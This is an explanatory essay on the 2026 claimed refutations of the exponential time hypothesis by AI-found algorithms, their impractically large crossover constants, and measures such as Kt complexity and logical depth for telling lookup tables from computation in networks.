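OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that one of the company's internal models found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, and that the result has been formalized in the proof checker Lean. According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since given an elementary 18-page proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

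*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with three variables, A, B and C, and two clauses, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight settings satisfy both clauses. Counting them would be easier if the clauses shared no variable, because one could then count the settings that satisfy each clause separately and multiply the two counts. The method replaces B in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) × B + T × C. The total then becomes 5 − 2T.

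When T is 1, the second clause contains only C and the problem splits. "A or B" has three good settings and C has one, so the total is 3. The machine can use this total and the line's slope, −2, to work back to T = 0, where the total is the true count, 5. For larger formulas the line becomes a curve of high degree, so the machine must find many values of T at which the problem almost splits, and do extra computation to handle the links that remain.

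The saving grows very slowly. The exponent in the running time changes from n to C × n × ln ln n / √(ln n), where C is a constant that OpenAI's paper doesn't state. Even if C were 1, the exponent would be 0.71n for a million variables and 0.38n for 10⁸⁰ variables, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary exponential algorithm already has an exponent of about 0.41n. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, the formula would give a shorter running time than exhaustive search only above about 10¹²⁶ variables.

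The real constants are much larger. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's parameters to calculate the problem size below which its two algorithms run an exhaustive search. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof to find where the proof guarantees a saving. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, did similar calculations for Anthropic's method.

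| Algorithm | Compared with | No proven gain below |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | exhaustive search | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| OpenAI, appendix, few clauses per variable | exhaustive search | 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses |
| Anthropic, one clause per variable | exhaustive search | about 2^8,000 clauses |
| Anthropic, one clause per variable | best known algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic, any formula | best known algorithms | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |

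OpenAI's appendix algorithm stops being an exhaustive search at 2^131,071 variables and clauses, well before the proof guarantees any saving. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) gives a far larger figure for OpenAI's result, 10 to the power of 10²⁵ variables, which came from ChatGPT. That figure probably reflects a condition in OpenAI's appendix that holds only when the logarithm of the input size is at least 2⁸⁵. Majdoddin sets this condition aside in his estimate. On any of these figures, the algorithm is useless for a formula that someone could write down, since the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

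Majdoddin explains why the distance is so great. Anthropic's method repeatedly applies the same construction to a network of tables. Each level squares the number of tables but divides the exponent by only about √2, so halving the exponent raises the number of tables to the fourth power. With proved improvements, Majdoddin lowers the threshold for one clause per variable from 2^33,858 to about 2^420 clauses, still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also proves that, for general formulas, no algorithm built on this plan can gain anything below about 2^6,000 variables.

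By contrast, an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 takes exponential time but is useful. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives its running time as the length of the formula times φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, φⁿ is about 1.6 billion times smaller than 2ⁿ. So this exponential algorithm is faster than the subexponential ones at every practical size.

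The refutation changed the theory less than the headlines suggested. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for any such ε. Many lower bounds that depended on the refuted hypothesis still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. The algorithms also don't help with problems such as the travelling salesman, as noted in Computational Complexity, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

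Theorists have long known that growth rates can mislead. Recht recalls that when Jack Edmonds defined a "good" algorithm in 1965 by how its running time grows, he also warned against applying any such criterion rigidly. For example, a running time of n^1,000 is polynomial, yet it exceeds 2ⁿ until n reaches about 13,700.

The growth argument still holds for addition, where the constants are small and known. The full table has 100 entries for one-digit numbers and 10,000 for two-digit numbers, while the carrying table has 200 for both, so the carrying table is smaller from two digits onward. An asymptotic claim about a network needs the same kind of check at the sizes the network handles.

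### Four measures for a single machine

Several measures apply at a fixed size. To compare them, suppose a machine has to add two six-digit numbers. It can join digits into an address, read a memory cell, and add or subtract 1, but it has no built-in instruction for adding two numbers. It could use the full table, the 200-entry table with carrying, or a short program that repeatedly adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second until the second reaches zero.

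The length of the instructions depends on the machine, so the table below uses assumed instruction lengths of 100 bits for the full table, 400 for carrying and 150 for counting. Each lookup or addition of 1 counts as one step.

| | Full table | Digit table with carrying | Counting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per question | 1 | 6 | up to 999,999 |
| Instructions and stored data | 2.1 × 10¹³ bits | about 1,260 bits | 150 bits |
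| Size as a share of the full table | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Extra storage for a seventh digit | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | none | none |
| Program length plus log of running time | 2.1 × 10¹³ | about 1,270 | 170 |
| Steps needed to rebuild the stored data | about 10¹² | about 200 | none |

The easiest measure to apply is a machine's size compared with the full table, and the storage estimates for networks already rely on it. A machine far smaller than the table can't contain it, but a machine with room for the table may still compute its answers. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Nanda and colleagues' network had room for about nine copies of the full table of sums modulo 113, but it computed the sums. The measure is also unreliable for small tasks. For adding one-digit numbers, the full table takes about 425 bits, and the carrying method, including its instructions, is three times larger.

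The fair comparison for a machine that answers only some questions is a table of the answers it gets right, rather than the full table. If the machine gets 1% of the sums right and is 1% of the full table's size, it may simply be storing those answers.

**Extra storage for one more digit** is a growth rate over a single step, so measuring it requires no claim about infinitely long inputs. For a network, this means training the smallest one that can add numbers of each length. A network that stored the full table would need more than 100 times as many parameters for each extra digit, a jump that even a rough measurement would reveal.

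But the smallest network that training can find may be much larger than the smallest that exists. The result also describes a pair of networks, and the one for five digits may work differently from the one for four. The measure can't distinguish the carrying method from the counting program, since neither needs more storage for five digits than for four.

**Levin's Kt complexity.** In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed scoring a program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The Kt complexity of an output is the lowest score of any program that produces it. This single number therefore reflects both the length of any table the program stores and the time the program takes to run.

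The score gives time very little weight, since doubling the running time adds only one bit and a million steps add only 20. The counting program therefore scores 170, far better than carrying at about 1,270. With 30-digit numbers, counting would take up to 10³⁰ steps, or about 30 trillion years at a billion steps per second, and would still score better than carrying, at 250. On these assumptions, carrying scores better only for numbers of about 340 digits or more.

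For networks, this ranking is misleading because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can't count to a million one step at a time. A more useful measure is the length of the shortest description that can produce the answers within a limited number of sequential steps.

Kt also depends on the choice of machine. An ordinary processor has a built-in instruction for addition, so its program for adding can be a single 32-bit instruction, with the circuitry doing all the carrying. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant, which is negligible beside 20 trillion bits but could reverse the ranking of two programs that are each a few hundred bits long.

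In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth, which is the time needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. A list of random coin tosses is shallow because its shortest description is a copy of the list, which is quick to print. A list of a trillion zeros is shallow too. An object is deep if it has a short description but takes a long computation to produce from that description.

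The full table of sums is shallow for its size. A short program can write it by adding 1 to each entry to get the next, which takes about one step per entry, hardly more than printing the table. A chess endgame tablebase is probably deep. The rules of chess fit in a short program, but computing the seven-piece table from them took months with known methods.

Depth is a property of the answers, so it can't show which of the three methods produced a particular sum. Unlike the other measures, it can distinguish one table from another. A table of coin tosses and a table of solved chess positions may be equally large and equally quick to consult, but only the chess table took a long computation to produce. The last row of the comparison applies this idea to what each machine stores. It reverses the ranking by steps per question, because the full table holds the results of about a trillion steps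 done in advance and the counting program holds none.

### When the computing happened

On a third view, the tradeoff changes the question rather than erasing or sharpening the line. Every sum in the full table was calculated earlier, so instead of asking whether the machine computes or looks up, one should ask when the computing happened and which inputs it covered.

This view easily accounts for the series of block sizes, because each row moves some work from after the question to before it, as partial evaluation does. Whether this reduces the total work depends on how many questions arrive. Filling the six-digit table takes about a trillion steps and then saves five lookups per question compared with carrying, so it reduces the total only after 200 billion questions. Compared with the counting program, which takes half a million steps per question on average, it does so after about 2 million.

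Coverage is one reason the algorithm and the table differ in more than when the work is done. Work done in advance helps only with questions that someone anticipated. The carrying program can add seven-digit numbers without preparation, but a machine that stores a trillion sums has no answers ready for them. Working ahead also requires somewhere to keep the results, so storage limits the table however much time there is to fill it.

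A critic might reply that a machine's history makes no difference to what it is. If a random number generator happened to print the full table of sums, the result would be identical to a table filled by an adding machine. The chance of this is about 1 in 2 to the power of 20 trillion, so in practice the table's contents are overwhelming evidence of how it arose.

Bennett proved more generally that a quick process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with a very small probability. Someone who finds a deep table can therefore infer that a long computation took place, even without any record of it. The contents of a shallow table, such as the table of sums, are evidence of a rule but not of a long computation.

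The view is hardest to apply to trained networks, because it isn't obvious which inputs their training covered. Training can prepare answers to questions that were never in the data. In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' railway experiments, most of the computation needed to find routes the network had never seen took place during training. So a correct answer to an unseen question doesn't prove that the network computed it when asked.

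On a large task, such as adding six-digit numbers chosen at random, a network without room for all the answers must do some of the work after the question arrives. Storage limits don't rule out a lookup table for small tasks, so Nanda and colleagues had to look inside their network to establish that it combines the angles afresh in every forward pass.
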